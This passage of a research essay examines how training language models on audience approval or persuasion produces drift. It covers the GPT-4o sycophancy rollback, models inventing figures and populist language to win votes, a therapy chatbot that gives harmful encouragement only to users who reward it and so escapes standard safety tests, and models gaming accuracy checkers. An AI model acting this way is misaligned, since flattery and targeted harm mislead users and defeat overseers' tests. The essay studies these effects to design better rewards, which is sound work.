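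The experiment does not show that safety training made models worse in some tasks, though readers could take the paper's title to mean this. The researchers tested base models only in the therapy task, and the results that reversed in other tasks concern model size.

Among gameable users, the harm score alone explained 65% of the variation in reward for political answers, 29% for advice and only 5% for therapy. In therapy, a model could please users harmlessly by asking them questions, but in politics it could gain little except by taking the user's side. Even the word "however" raised the reward for political answers, apparently because many of them described the opposing view before explaining why the user was right. The therapy figure is low partly because the models wrote few harmful answers in that task, so it doesn't prove that those users cared less about being encouraged.

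### Persuasion and accuracy

The evidence so far comes from simulated users. Hackenburg and colleagues instead had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a fact-checking model to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

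The reward model that made the open Llama models more persuasive also reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. The loss is small, but neither rivalry nor damage from fine-tuning can explain it, because the models had no opponent and the reward model chose among their replies without changing their weights.

Fine-tuning on successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion. This method resembles El and Zou's RFT more than the reward model does, so the result is evidence against the idea that imitating whatever persuaded an audience always lowers accuracy. However, some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have become more accurate simply by imitating a stronger model.

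The largest loss of accuracy was between two versions of GPT-4o. The version from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed how their training differed, so a reward for persuasion or approval may not have caused these differences.

False claims may accompany whatever persuades people without being persuasive themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than a model told simply to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive. The number of claims, whether true or false, did predict persuasion. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions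 were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. This means the most persuasive combinations produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions.

In terms of s = u + b, listeners seem to credit a claim whether or not it is true, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes a similar problem with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

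The researchers assigned each model its position, so the study can't show whether rewarding persuasion would make a model's politics more extreme. They also rewarded changes of opinion, which are not quite the same as approval, since people can change their minds without enjoying the conversation.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

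OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The formula for s helps explain why a modest addition could matter. If the main reward penalises flattery and the ratings favour it, shifting weight towards the ratings can turn a small penalty into a small bonus, so that training increases flattery instead of reducing it.

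The tests before release had the same weakness as the new reward. The small number of users who tried the updated model liked it, but their approval again measured s and could not show how much of s was b. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the signals from users were positive. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

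This case is much weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no sycophancy rates for versions with and without the new reward. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. The case does show that a large company can miss the problem when its checks rely on the audience's approval.

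OpenAI competes with other companies for users, and it does not say whether this influenced its decision to train on user ratings or to release the update despite the testers' doubts. Competition between companies could affect which reward they choose even if the reward itself does not depend on a rival. The experiments on lone models also cannot show whether a rival would make a difference, because none of them tested a model with a competitor addressing the same audience. A rival might have left the sycophancy and false claims unchanged or made them much worse.

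## Paying for accuracy instead of engagement

El and Zou's experiments did not include a condition in which drafts still competed but the more accurate one won. If models trained this way do not drift, ranking alone is not enough to cause drift. If they drift as much as models trained on voters' choices, the voters' preferences are probably not the cause, and the remaining possible causes are the ranking itself and the side effects of fine-tuning.

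Asking for accuracy in the prompt is not enough, since El and Zou did that and most of the harm rates still rose. Accuracy has to affect which messages the model learns from, and an experimenter can arrange this in three ways:

- replace the voters with a fact-checker, who picks the winning draft
- keep the voters, but take points from a draft when a checker finds a falsehood in it
- keep the voters and the scoring, but show the voters the source text

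Replacing the voters removes approval from the reward. A penalty keeps approval but lowers the reward for lying. Showing voters the source changes only what they know, so if fabrication fell, the voters' ignorance would explain the drift better than a preference for false claims.

### What a fact-checker would select

Before training, 5.70% of Qwen's speeches contained an invented figure and 26.69% used populist language. At that rate of invention, 0.943² = 89% of pairs of independent drafts would contain no invented figures. A perfect fact-checker would score both drafts in such a pair equally, so the tie-breaking rule would decide the winner.

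If the voters break the ties, the model keeps a draft with an invented figure only when both drafts have one. That happens in 0.3% of pairs, so fabrication nearly disappears. But the voters still decide 89% of pairs, and they prefer populism. If populist drafts are no more likely than others to contain invented figures, populist language rises to about 29.6%, compared with 30.0% when El and Zou trained on votes alone.

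An accuracy reward can remove fabrication but leave populism, because a fact-checker cannot test a phrase like "the system is broken". A candidate can also attack an opponent using only true statements, and the audience may well reward the attack. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people are much more likely to share posts about their political opponents, and that mentioning opponents predicts sharing better than emotional language does.

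If a coin flip breaks the ties instead, populism should stay at 26.69%, but 89% of the training drafts are then chosen at random. If the model did not drift under this rule, the reason might only be that the checker had little influence. For a fair comparison, both arms should train on the same number of pairs in which their judge had a clear preference. The checker could also score something that varies more between drafts, such as how much of the biography each speech reports correctly.

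### The price of a fabricated detail

Let the prize for winning be 1, and suppose that a fabricated detail raises a writer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The fabrication is worth 0.05 of a prize before any penalty. If a checker detects it with probability q and the penalty is P, the expected cost is qP, so fabrication pays unless

qP > 0.05

At 20% detection, the penalty must exceed 0.25, or a quarter of the prize.

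A checker that sometimes flags honest messages is a weaker deterrent, because it penalizes honest writers too. If it flags 2% of honest messages, the condition becomes (q − 0.02)P > 0.05.

| Detection rate | Penalty needed, no false alarms | Penalty needed, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

False alarms matter most when detection is poor. At 5% detection, they raise the necessary penalty from one whole prize to one and two-thirds.

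A dishonest rival doesn't change the break-even point if the two fabrications cancel out. Against a rival who fabricates, an honest writer wins 45% of the time and a dishonest one 50%, so fabricating still adds 5 percentage points. A penalty slightly below the break-even point can leave both writers worse off than if both were honest. With 20% detection and a penalty of 0.2, a writer who fabricates gains 0.05 and loses 0.04 in expected penalties, so both fabricate. Each still wins half the time, but their average reward is 0.46 instead of 0.50.

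In rejection fine-tuning, the size of a penalty matters only if it changes which draft the model imitates. The simplest approach is to disqualify any draft that the checker flags. If the checker catches 20% of fabricated drafts, a fabricated draft that would have beaten a sound one 55% of the time now wins only 0.55 × 0.8 = 44% of the time, so training makes fabrication rarer. Any detection rate above about 9% would have this effect.

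The detection rate will differ between kinds of dishonesty. A checker with the biography can easily spot an invented statistic, but might miss a real one used misleadingly. If it catches 80% of fabrications and 10% of misrepresentations, a penalty of 0.25 lowers the average reward for a fabrication by 0.2 and for a misrepresentation by only 0.025. If both win the same number of votes, a model trained under this penalty would learn to misrepresent instead of fabricate. The penalty would then appear to have worked in an experiment that measured only fabrication.

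A penalty that works in training may also fail when it is stated in a prompt. In the meme market, for example, a 50% risk of removal did not deter the models. In training, a model does not have to weigh the odds correctly, because the penalty directly changes what it learns to imitate.

### Showing voters the biography

With the candidate's biography beside the two speeches, a voter could notice an invented statistic and hold it against the candidate.

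Researchers could test this before training by showing simulated voters the same pairs of speeches with and without the biography, and counting how often a speech with an invented figure beats one that has none. Solving the selection formula for Qwen's election results gave a win rate of about 62% for speeches with invented figures. If the biography lowered that rate below 50%, training on the votes should reduce fabrication, even though the reward would still be relative and depend on approval. The biography should have less effect on populist language, which it rarely contradicts.

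### Documents that adapt to a ranking model

Web publishers increasingly write for language models that rank pages or choose which ones to cite. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated publishers who keep editing their documents to please one such model. The simulation covered six subject areas and repeated four steps for 20 rounds:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents that compete to answer each query.
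2. A statistical model picks the five features that best distinguish the top 10% of documents from the rest. It chooses from 25, including length, headings and the density of citations.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the other documents to bring those features closer to the winners' average.
4. In every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rates each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5.

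The main result is the correlation between a document's quality rating and how closely its features match the winners' features. A high correlation means that winning features also tend to appear in highly rated documents.

| Subject area | Correlation, start → end | Average quality, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 |
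| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average, so the winning features became a poorer guide to quality. If the true change were zero, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32. However, the correlations were weak from the start, and they did not fall steadily. In news, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start. The edits hardly made the documents themselves worse, and their quality fell by about 0.03 points on average.

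Gao and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they kept ranking the documents but didn't edit them. They report only that the documents stayed equally similar to one another, which was inevitable because nobody had changed them. The other, more useful control rewrote the documents but targeted randomly chosen features. The correlation then changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the rewriting followed the ranking. This suggests that rewriting to follow the ranking lowered the correlation more than rewriting alone did.

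The debate result is shaky, though. The control started at 0.009 and the main experiment at 0.104. That difference is larger than the fall the experiment was meant to explain. Another run differed only in how often documents were rewritten, yet it started at 0.050 before any rewriting. Because the starting values vary so much, the agreement across six areas is better evidence than the size of the effect in any one of them.

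The rewriting model was instructed not to invent facts, but an audit of 3,472 rewrites found fabrications in 3.4%. Gao and colleagues argue that these errors did not build up, because later rewrites passed the audit at least as often as early ones. But the audit compared each rewrite only with the version just before it, so it would miss a fabrication carried over from an earlier round. Documents that never reached the top 10% would go through nearly six rewrites on average. If each rewrite had an independent 3.4% chance of adding a fabrication, about 18% of these documents would have acquired at least one by the end.

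For half of the subject areas, the ranking model's instructions were to put the most "relevant and helpful" documents first. The correlation still fell, although the quality judge was rating something similar. Asking a ranking model for the right thing may therefore not be enough if writers can learn which superficial features it favours. The simulation never ranks documents on checked accuracy, so it can't show whether doing so would have kept the correlation from falling.

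#### Search agents trained to win

In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write short documents that would rank first in a search. The models learned from pairs of documents, one ranked at the top and the other at the bottom. The ranking programs mostly measured how closely a document's meaning matched the query, so they did not obviously reward flattery or outrage.

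Unlike El and Zou's models, these agents faced outside rivals. In contests between five agents, the best one won 60% of the rounds, compared with the 20% expected by chance. It had trained on documents from earlier contests between copies of itself. The same model won only 29% when it trained on documents written without any contest, so training on the contest documents helped it win.

Training to win did not make the agent less faithful to its starting text. Mordo and colleagues measured faithfulness roughly as the share of a document's sentences that a classifier labeled as following from the original. In a separate test, agents revised documents from an earlier contest between students. The trained agent scored 0.408, the untrained version 0.350 and the students 0.788, so the agents' poor faithfulness was present before training. Larger untrained models scored between 0.666 and 0.936,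 and the most faithful of them also gained the most in the rankings.

This is some evidence that training a model to win a ranking doesn't necessarily make it less faithful, at least when the ranking doesn't reward false or provocative content. The evidence comes from one trained model, and faithfulness is not the same as truth. New information counts against the agent even if it's true, but copying a false sentence from the original doesn't.

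Mordo and colleagues left training for both rank and faithfulness to future work. Gao and colleagues mention one attempt at a similar balance, Liu and Xu's 2026 method FeatGEO, which adjusts a document's features to improve both its quality and its chance of being cited. To test what causes drift, researchers would need to run such a method with and without the accuracy term and measure divisiveness as well as quality.

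### Changing what people see and what they earn

Some of the clearest tests of engagement and accuracy rewards used people instead of models. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected about twenty tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. Ten were the top tweets in Twitter's ranking, which was based on predicted engagement, and ten were the newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets, including by whether they wanted to see more like them.

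The tweets Twitter selected contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), partisanship (0.24) and political hostility (0.24) than the newest tweets. Users liked the selected political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values users say they hold.

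Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's tweets by what the user had asked for and kept the top ten. This comes closest to the proposed arm because it still ranks tweets and changes only the basis for ranking them. The new selection had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. Hostile content fell sharply when Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, so the rule for ties made a large difference, as it did with the campaign speeches.

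This experiment selected existing tweets, so it cannot show how authors would adapt to a new reward. The ranking by what users wanted to see was exploratory and limited to about twenty tweets per person. The tweets users want to see are also not necessarily accurate.

#### Trust buttons

In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) changed the feedback people got for sharing posts. In one of their six experiments, 288 people saw 100 posts, half of them false, and chose which to share. One group then saw how many other people had liked or disliked each post they shared, another saw how many had trusted or distrusted it, and a control group got no feedback.

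With trust or distrust counts, people shared true posts at a rate 18 percentage points higher than false ones, compared with 8.5 points higher with like or dislike counts. Given how often each group shared, this means that people shared about 22% of false posts under trust feedback and about 30% under like feedback. Overall sharing did not differ significantly, so the gain in accuracy did not come from people sharing less.

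The group with no feedback had a gap of 8.4 points, almost the same as the group with likes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a better reward improves what people share, but it provides no evidence that likes made them share more falsehoods. If models behaved the same way, an accuracy reward could reduce false content even where engagement had not caused it. An experimenter might then wrongly blame engagement, so the design needs an arm with neither reward.

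#### Money for being right

In the first experiment of *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) asked 462 US adults to judge whether 16 political headlines were true, and offered half of them up to a dollar for correct answers. Payment raised the average from 10.4 correct answers to 11.0. It also reduced partisan bias, the tendency to believe headlines that suit one's own party, by 31%. Most of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other party, which people believed 38% of the time without payment and 52% with it. Payment had no clear effect on belief in false headlines.

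In their second experiment, with 998 people, Rathje and colleagues used a factorial design to test two payments, one for accuracy and one for predicting which headlines members of one's own party would like. They meant the second payment to imitate social media. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 16.

| | No payment for predicting party's likes | Payment for predicting party's likes |
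|---|---|---|
| No payment for accuracy | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Payment for accuracy | 11.0 | 10.4 |

Paying for accuracy raised the score by 0.8 on average, and paying for predictions of popularity lowered it by 0.4. The interaction between the two payments was not significant. People who received both payments did not score significantly better than people who received neither, so an accuracy reward may lose much of its effect when a reward for popularity is also offered. They were also more willing than the unpaid group to share headlines that suited their party, whether true or false. Paying for accuracy had improved their judgement a little but had not made them less partisan in what they wanted to share.

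A third experiment hid the name of the news outlet from some participants. Payment appeared to help less when the name was hidden, but the difference was not significant and the experiment had little power to detect one. An outlet's name is also much less informative than the source text that voters would see in the arm described above.

Paying for accuracy can only help people who can recognise the truth. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) used 20 unfamiliar claims based on social science findings, and altered half of the claims to make them false. Paying 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each mistake reduced partisan bias by about a third. Raising the stakes to $1.50 did no better, reducing bias by about a fifth.

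Stein and colleagues also varied the penalty for accepting a false claim. In one condition, people earned $1.50 for accepting a true claim and lost $0.50 for accepting a false one, so accepting a claim was worthwhile if they were at least 25% sure it was true. In another, they earned $0.50 and lost $1.50, which raised the threshold to 75%. Rejecting a claim cost nothing in either condition. Partisan bias remained substantial in both, and Stein and colleagues conclude that many people sincerely believed the false claims that suited their politics.

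A prompted model might fail in the same way if it cannot identify its claim as false. Training can discourage that kind of claim even then, because it uses a checker's verdicts. But those verdicts have to be correct, and unfamiliar claims are hard for checkers to judge too.

### When the accuracy judge becomes the target

A model can learn to score well on a measure of accuracy without becoming more accurate or useful. If the speech with fewer unsupported claims wins, a speech with no factual claims can't lose. A model could then learn to write only slogans, and the accuracy reward would *increase* populism.

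Rewarding supported claims avoids this problem but can favor speeches that make more claims, even if they also contain more errors. Suppose a speech gains a point for each supported claim and loses c points for each unsupported one, and the model gets 90% of its claims right. Each extra claim adds 0.9 − 0.1c points on average, so adding claims raises the expected score when c is below 9. With c = 1, a speech with twenty claims scores 16 points on average and a speech with ten scores 8, although the longer speech averages two errors instead of one.

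The judge can also be wrong about individual claims. Gao and colleagues compared their quality judge with three people who rated 60 documents, and found a correlation of 0.58. Some of the mismatch arose because the people disagreed with one another. But the judge saw only the query and the document and could not check the claims, so its accuracy rating partly measured whether a document sounded right. A model trained on such ratings could learn to sound right, much as the fair judge in the debates gave credit for sounding confident.

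Trust buttons have the same weakness. Globig and colleagues' participants chose among posts that others had written, so they could earn more trust only by choosing better posts. A language model writes its own posts, so it could earn trust by adopting a sober tone or citing impressive sources that do not support its claims.

Researchers can look for this problem by training on one checker and measuring the results with others, including people who have the source text. If the training checker's scores keep improving while the other scores stall or fall, the model is exploiting the checker. Drift in the accuracy arm would then be another case of proxy misspecification, not evidence that ranking causes drift regardless of what the judge rewards.

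## Who is in the audience

The same reward can favour different messages when different people do the judging. Simple voting theory predicts that a whole electorate will reward moderation. If voters are arranged from left to right by their views and each backs the nearer of two candidates, the candidate closer to the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, wins. Both candidates therefore have a reason to move to the middle. The economists Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs developed this idea in 1929 and 1957. It assumes that everyone votes and knows where both candidates stand.

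### Messages that mostly reach supporters

Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro (2005), in *Strategic Extremism*, explain why a party that cares only about votes might still move away from the political center. Some people vote only if a party excites them, and a party's supporters are more likely than its opponents to hear what it says. A speech at a private rally can therefore bring out supporters without provoking opponents to vote.

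In the version of their model with one political issue, a party does best at the average preferred position of the people who hear its message:

x = Σ hᵢxᵢ / Σ hᵢ

Here xᵢ is person i's preferred position, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and hᵢ is the chance that this person hears the message. If everyone is equally likely to hear it, x is the average position of the whole population, which is 0 when opinion is evenly balanced.

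Now suppose opinion is spread evenly, and a church whose members are the most right-wing people in the country passes on the party's message. Members are 1.5 times as likely as other people to hear it. If they make up 10% of the population, the party's best position is only 0.04, because they have few votes. The best position reaches its maximum of 0.10 when members make up 45% of the population. It falls to 0.03 when they make up 90%, because they are then much like the country as a whole. If only members heard the message, the best position with a 45% group would be 0.55.

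Glaeser and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. Religion was most closely linked to right-wing politics where about half the population attended church at least monthly, and the link was weak where almost everyone or almost no one did.

This theory cannot explain the populism in El and Zou's speeches, because every simulated voter read both drafts and had to choose one. A real campaign could send a model's speeches to a list of supporters and train the model on which of them then turned out or donated. That reward would favour more extreme speeches than El and Zou's reward did, even if the district's residents were the same.

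### Readers who trust what they already believe

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models newspapers whose readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. When readers share a belief, all the newspapers slant towards it, and competition lowers prices without improving accuracy. When readers disagree, the newspapers divide the market between them and slant towards extreme positions, although someone who read them all could still get an unbiased picture. Adding a rival in an experiment could therefore push messages apart when the audience is divided but not when it is uniform.

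Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, show that a writer's wish for a good reputation can work against accuracy. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that claim A is true and claim B is false. A news outlet is equally likely to be good, in which case it always reports the truth, or bad, in which case it tosses a coin. The reader's confidence that the outlet is good rises from 50% to 62% if it reports A and falls to 29% if it reports B. Even a reader with no taste for flattery will trust the outlet more for agreeing, so an outlet that wants trust has a reason to slant its reports towards what its readers already believe.

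The incentive changes if the reader later learns the truth. If B turns out to be true, the reader's confidence in an outlet that reported B rises to 67%, and the reader knows that an outlet that reported A is bad. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias when readers get independent evidence, and they also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. El and Zou's voters never got independent evidence.

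### How many partisans it takes

Suppose partisans choose an extreme draft over a moderate one with probability 0.9, and everyone else chooses it with probability 0.35. If partisans are a share q of the audience, the extreme draft's expected share of the vote is

0.9q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.35 + 0.55q

This passes 50% when q exceeds 0.15/0.55, or about 27%.

Each 10-point increase in the share of partisans adds 5.5 points to the expected vote, whatever the starting share. A majority rule makes this gradual change more abrupt, because training keeps the winning draft however narrowly it wins. The table assumes that people vote independently and that a coin flip settles ties.

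| Partisans in the audience | Expected vote for the extreme draft | Chance it wins with 20 voters | Chance it wins with 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.5% | 18% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 46.0% | 34% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 51.5% | 56% | 86% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 77% | above 99.9% |

A model trained with an audience of 1,000 voters would almost always imitate the moderate draft if 20% of the voters were partisans, and the extreme draft if 40% were. Two research teams with different audiences could therefore reach opposite conclusions about competition, even if they used the same model, reward and training method.

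If the reward were each draft's share of the vote, the push would be much weaker near the threshold. With 30% partisans, the two drafts would earn 51.5 and 48.5 points. The push would still reverse direction at 27%, so a long training run could reach the same result, but a short one would produce less drift. But GRPO rescales scores, which would remove much of this difference.

A majority vote also magnifies weak preferences. The earlier selection formula implied that populist drafts won about 58% of Qwen's contests against drafts without populism. Twenty independent voters would produce that win rate if they chose the populist draft only about 52% of the time on average.

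All the partisans in the example support the candidate's party. Suppose instead that 30% of voters are partisans of the candidate's party, 30% are partisans of the other party who choose the extreme draft with probability 0.1, and 40% are unaligned. The extreme draft's expected vote is then 44%, so it usually loses. If the campaign shows the drafts only to its own partisans and the unaligned voters, the expected vote rises to 59%.

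### El and Zou's two audiences

El and Zou ran their experiments with the film characters as the audience and again with a second audience. For the second, they randomly chose each person's age (between 16 and 70), sex, education level, income level, and whether the person lived in the city or the country.

The first two columns of figures below show the published average change in each harm rate, relative to the untrained model, across two models and two training methods. Because the untrained models' rates differed between the two experiments, the last two columns use the average of the two starting rates as the baseline for both audiences. This adjustment makes sense if both experiments used the same test texts.

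| Harm | Film characters | Demographic profiles | Film characters, shared baseline | Demographic profiles, shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populism in speeches | +9.8% | +19.3% | +15.5% | +13.1% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% | +18.0% | +26.9% |
| Invented figures in speeches | +25.4% | 0.0% | +22.2% | +2.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | +22.1% | −5.7% | +10.5% | +2.9% |
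| Invented figures in posts | +71.1% | +9.2% | +45.1% | +19.1% |

All four trained versions used slightly less populist language after training on the demographic audience's votes than after training on the film characters' votes. The published percentage rise in populism was twice as large for the demographic audience only because the untrained models happened to start lower in that comparison. For misrepresentation, using the shared baseline reverses the order of the two audiences, and much of the demographic figure comes from one model, Llama after TFB.

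Invented figures in speeches are the best evidence that the audience mattered. Across the four trained versions, the probe flagged about 277 of 4,096 speeches with the film characters and 234 with the demographic profiles. If the speeches were independent, this gap would be about two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The models did not need the extra invented figures to win votes, since their average excess win rate in elections after TFB was 6.0 points with the demographic profiles and 4.0 with the film characters.

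The models differed greatly on posts, which the average does not show. Invented figures rose by 77.4% in Qwen's posts after TFB and fell in the other three trained versions. After TFB, Qwen invented figures in 4.79% of its posts with either audience.

El and Zou suggest that populism and exaggerated marketing appeal to most kinds of people, whereas disinformation and unsafe encouragement may appeal to people with a particular worldview or life experience, which would show up in a biography but not in a list of demographic facts. They offer this as one plausible factor, and it fits the results for speeches, but the experiment does not test it. The film biographies also contain more text and more emotion than the profiles, and either difference could have changed how the simulated voters responded.

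The bigger limitation is that neither audience varied in partisanship. Neither the demographic profiles nor the two published sample biographies, of Dorothy and the *Galaxy Quest* actor, mention party or ideology. The same model, gpt-4o-mini, simulated every person in both audiences, so its preferences probably influenced both sets of votes. The experiment therefore can't show whether a tipping point exists or where it lies.

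Partisan voters might have made a large difference. The 2026 study *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* tested six open models on real political messages and found that giving the models a partisan persona made their endorsements more polarised, particularly for messages that used persuasion techniques.

### Varying the share of people who want approval

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, directly varied the make-up of an audience. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no rival, to comfort simulated users. The reward was each user's final emotional state. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers set the share of these validation-seekers at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

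They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Forum readers had judged half the posters at fault and half not. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers in the audience left this at 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the audience's share of validation-seekers raised it by 3.1 points according to one judging model and 4.4 according to another.

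After training, the models could still tell the two kinds of poster apart, and they also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault. That share rose from 61% before training to between 67% and 78% in the runs with 24.6% validation-seekers. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a lower bar for everyone. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points even when they asked the model to be honest if they were in the wrong, compared with 12.7 points when they made no request.

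Unlike the majority vote in the example, this audience produced a gradual change at shares of validation-seekers well below half. Each conversation earned its own reward, so a minority could influence training without outvoting anyone. The models also rarely challenged users during training, so users who wanted honesty had little chance to reward it. But individual runs varied a lot. In one pair of runs that started from the same random seed, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 13.4 points with 24.6% validation-seekers and by 10.6 points with 50%. Only four shares were tested, so there could still be a threshold between two of them.

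The result is fairly strong evidence that audience composition can cause drift by itself. General damage from fine-tuning can't explain it, because the models trained without validation-seekers did not drift. When the researchers replaced the emotional reward with a general rating of the conversation, the difference between audiences with 0% and 50% validation-seekers shrank from 17.4 to 13.1 points for honesty requests. The main limitation is that nearly all the evidence comes from one model and one simulator. A Llama model also became more approving in one run without validation-seekers.

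### Singling out vulnerable users

A model that can recognise the users who reward bad behaviour can behave badly only towards them. Williams and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a simulated therapy chatbot. They made only 2% of the users gameable, meaning ready to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give these users that encouragement and gave suitable advice to nearly everyone else. It identified the gameable users from notes on their background, and the effect persisted when the notes did not call them gullible.

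Such a small group is enough when the model can tell users apart. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a harmful answer earns 1 point from them and loses 1 point with anyone else, while a sound answer does the reverse. A model that can't tell users apart averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points by giving harmful answers, so it will avoid them. A model that can tell them apart earns 1 point from everyone by giving each group the answer it rewards. The group's size then doesn't affect which answer scores best with its members, although a very small group provides fewer training examples.

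A public speech is different because every voter hears the same words, and 2% of voters can rarely decide the result. El and Zou's experiments could not have produced this kind of targeting, but a campaign could if it used a chatbot to talk to voters one at a time. Models may not need special training to do this. Bisbee and colleagues found in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) that models adjusted their agreement and confidence to a user's apparent politics in most conversations.

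In more recent experiments where half the users were gameable, Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models treated the two groups differently. Zhang and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on what the model can see about each user. When they stated each user's goal during training, the model told at least 96% of validation-seekers that they had done nothing wrong, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. When they hid the goal, the user's opening message gave only weak clues to it, and the model became more lenient with everyone.

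Ordinary safety tests can miss both outcomes. When 2% of the training users were gameable, Williams and colleagues' model scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original on a sycophancy test while endorsing at-fault posters 6 to 25 percentage points more often. An average over all users would also hide targeting. If a model harmed every member of a 2% group and nobody else, a sample of 100 conversations would contain about two harmful ones. Experiments on audience composition therefore need to report harm separately for each kind of person.

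### Do simulated audiences resemble real ones?

Nearly all this evidence depends on language models that simulate people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) checked such models against real opinions in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* They took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that change their mind. Each pair had one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

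The models did only slightly better than chance. They scored between 0.079 and 0.178 on Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini, the model El and Zou used for their audiences, scored lowest. Because half the replies had succeeded, its score means it was right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Asking many simulated people can help only if they make different mistakes. If twenty independent judges are each right 54% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 64% of the time. If one model plays all twenty, they will probably share many mistakes, so the improvement will be smaller. Using a different model for each person might not solve this, because Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the human posters.

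Their task was harder than El and Zou's in one respect. The models had to predict whether a particular stranger would change their mind, knowing only what that person had posted, which a human reader might also find difficult. El and Zou's voters only had to say which of two drafts they preferred. In El and Zou's sales task, real shoppers preferred the trained model's descriptions, as the simulated shoppers had. The test with real shoppers covered one model and one training method, and El and Zou did not repeat it for speeches or posts, where the audience's politics and knowledge of the news matter more.

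As El and Zou point out, simulated customers are a fairly realistic test if AI agents do people's shopping. For human audiences, the likely errors depend on the harm. Chen and colleagues found that emotional appeals persuaded people more than the models' judgements implied, so simulated voters may understate how much support an angry, populist speech would win. Simulated readers may instead overstate the appeal of invented figures. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise a fabrication, whereas their simulated readers chose between two posts without seeing the article. A real audience might therefore have rewarded more populism and less disinformation than theirs did.

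## An experiment that would separate the causes

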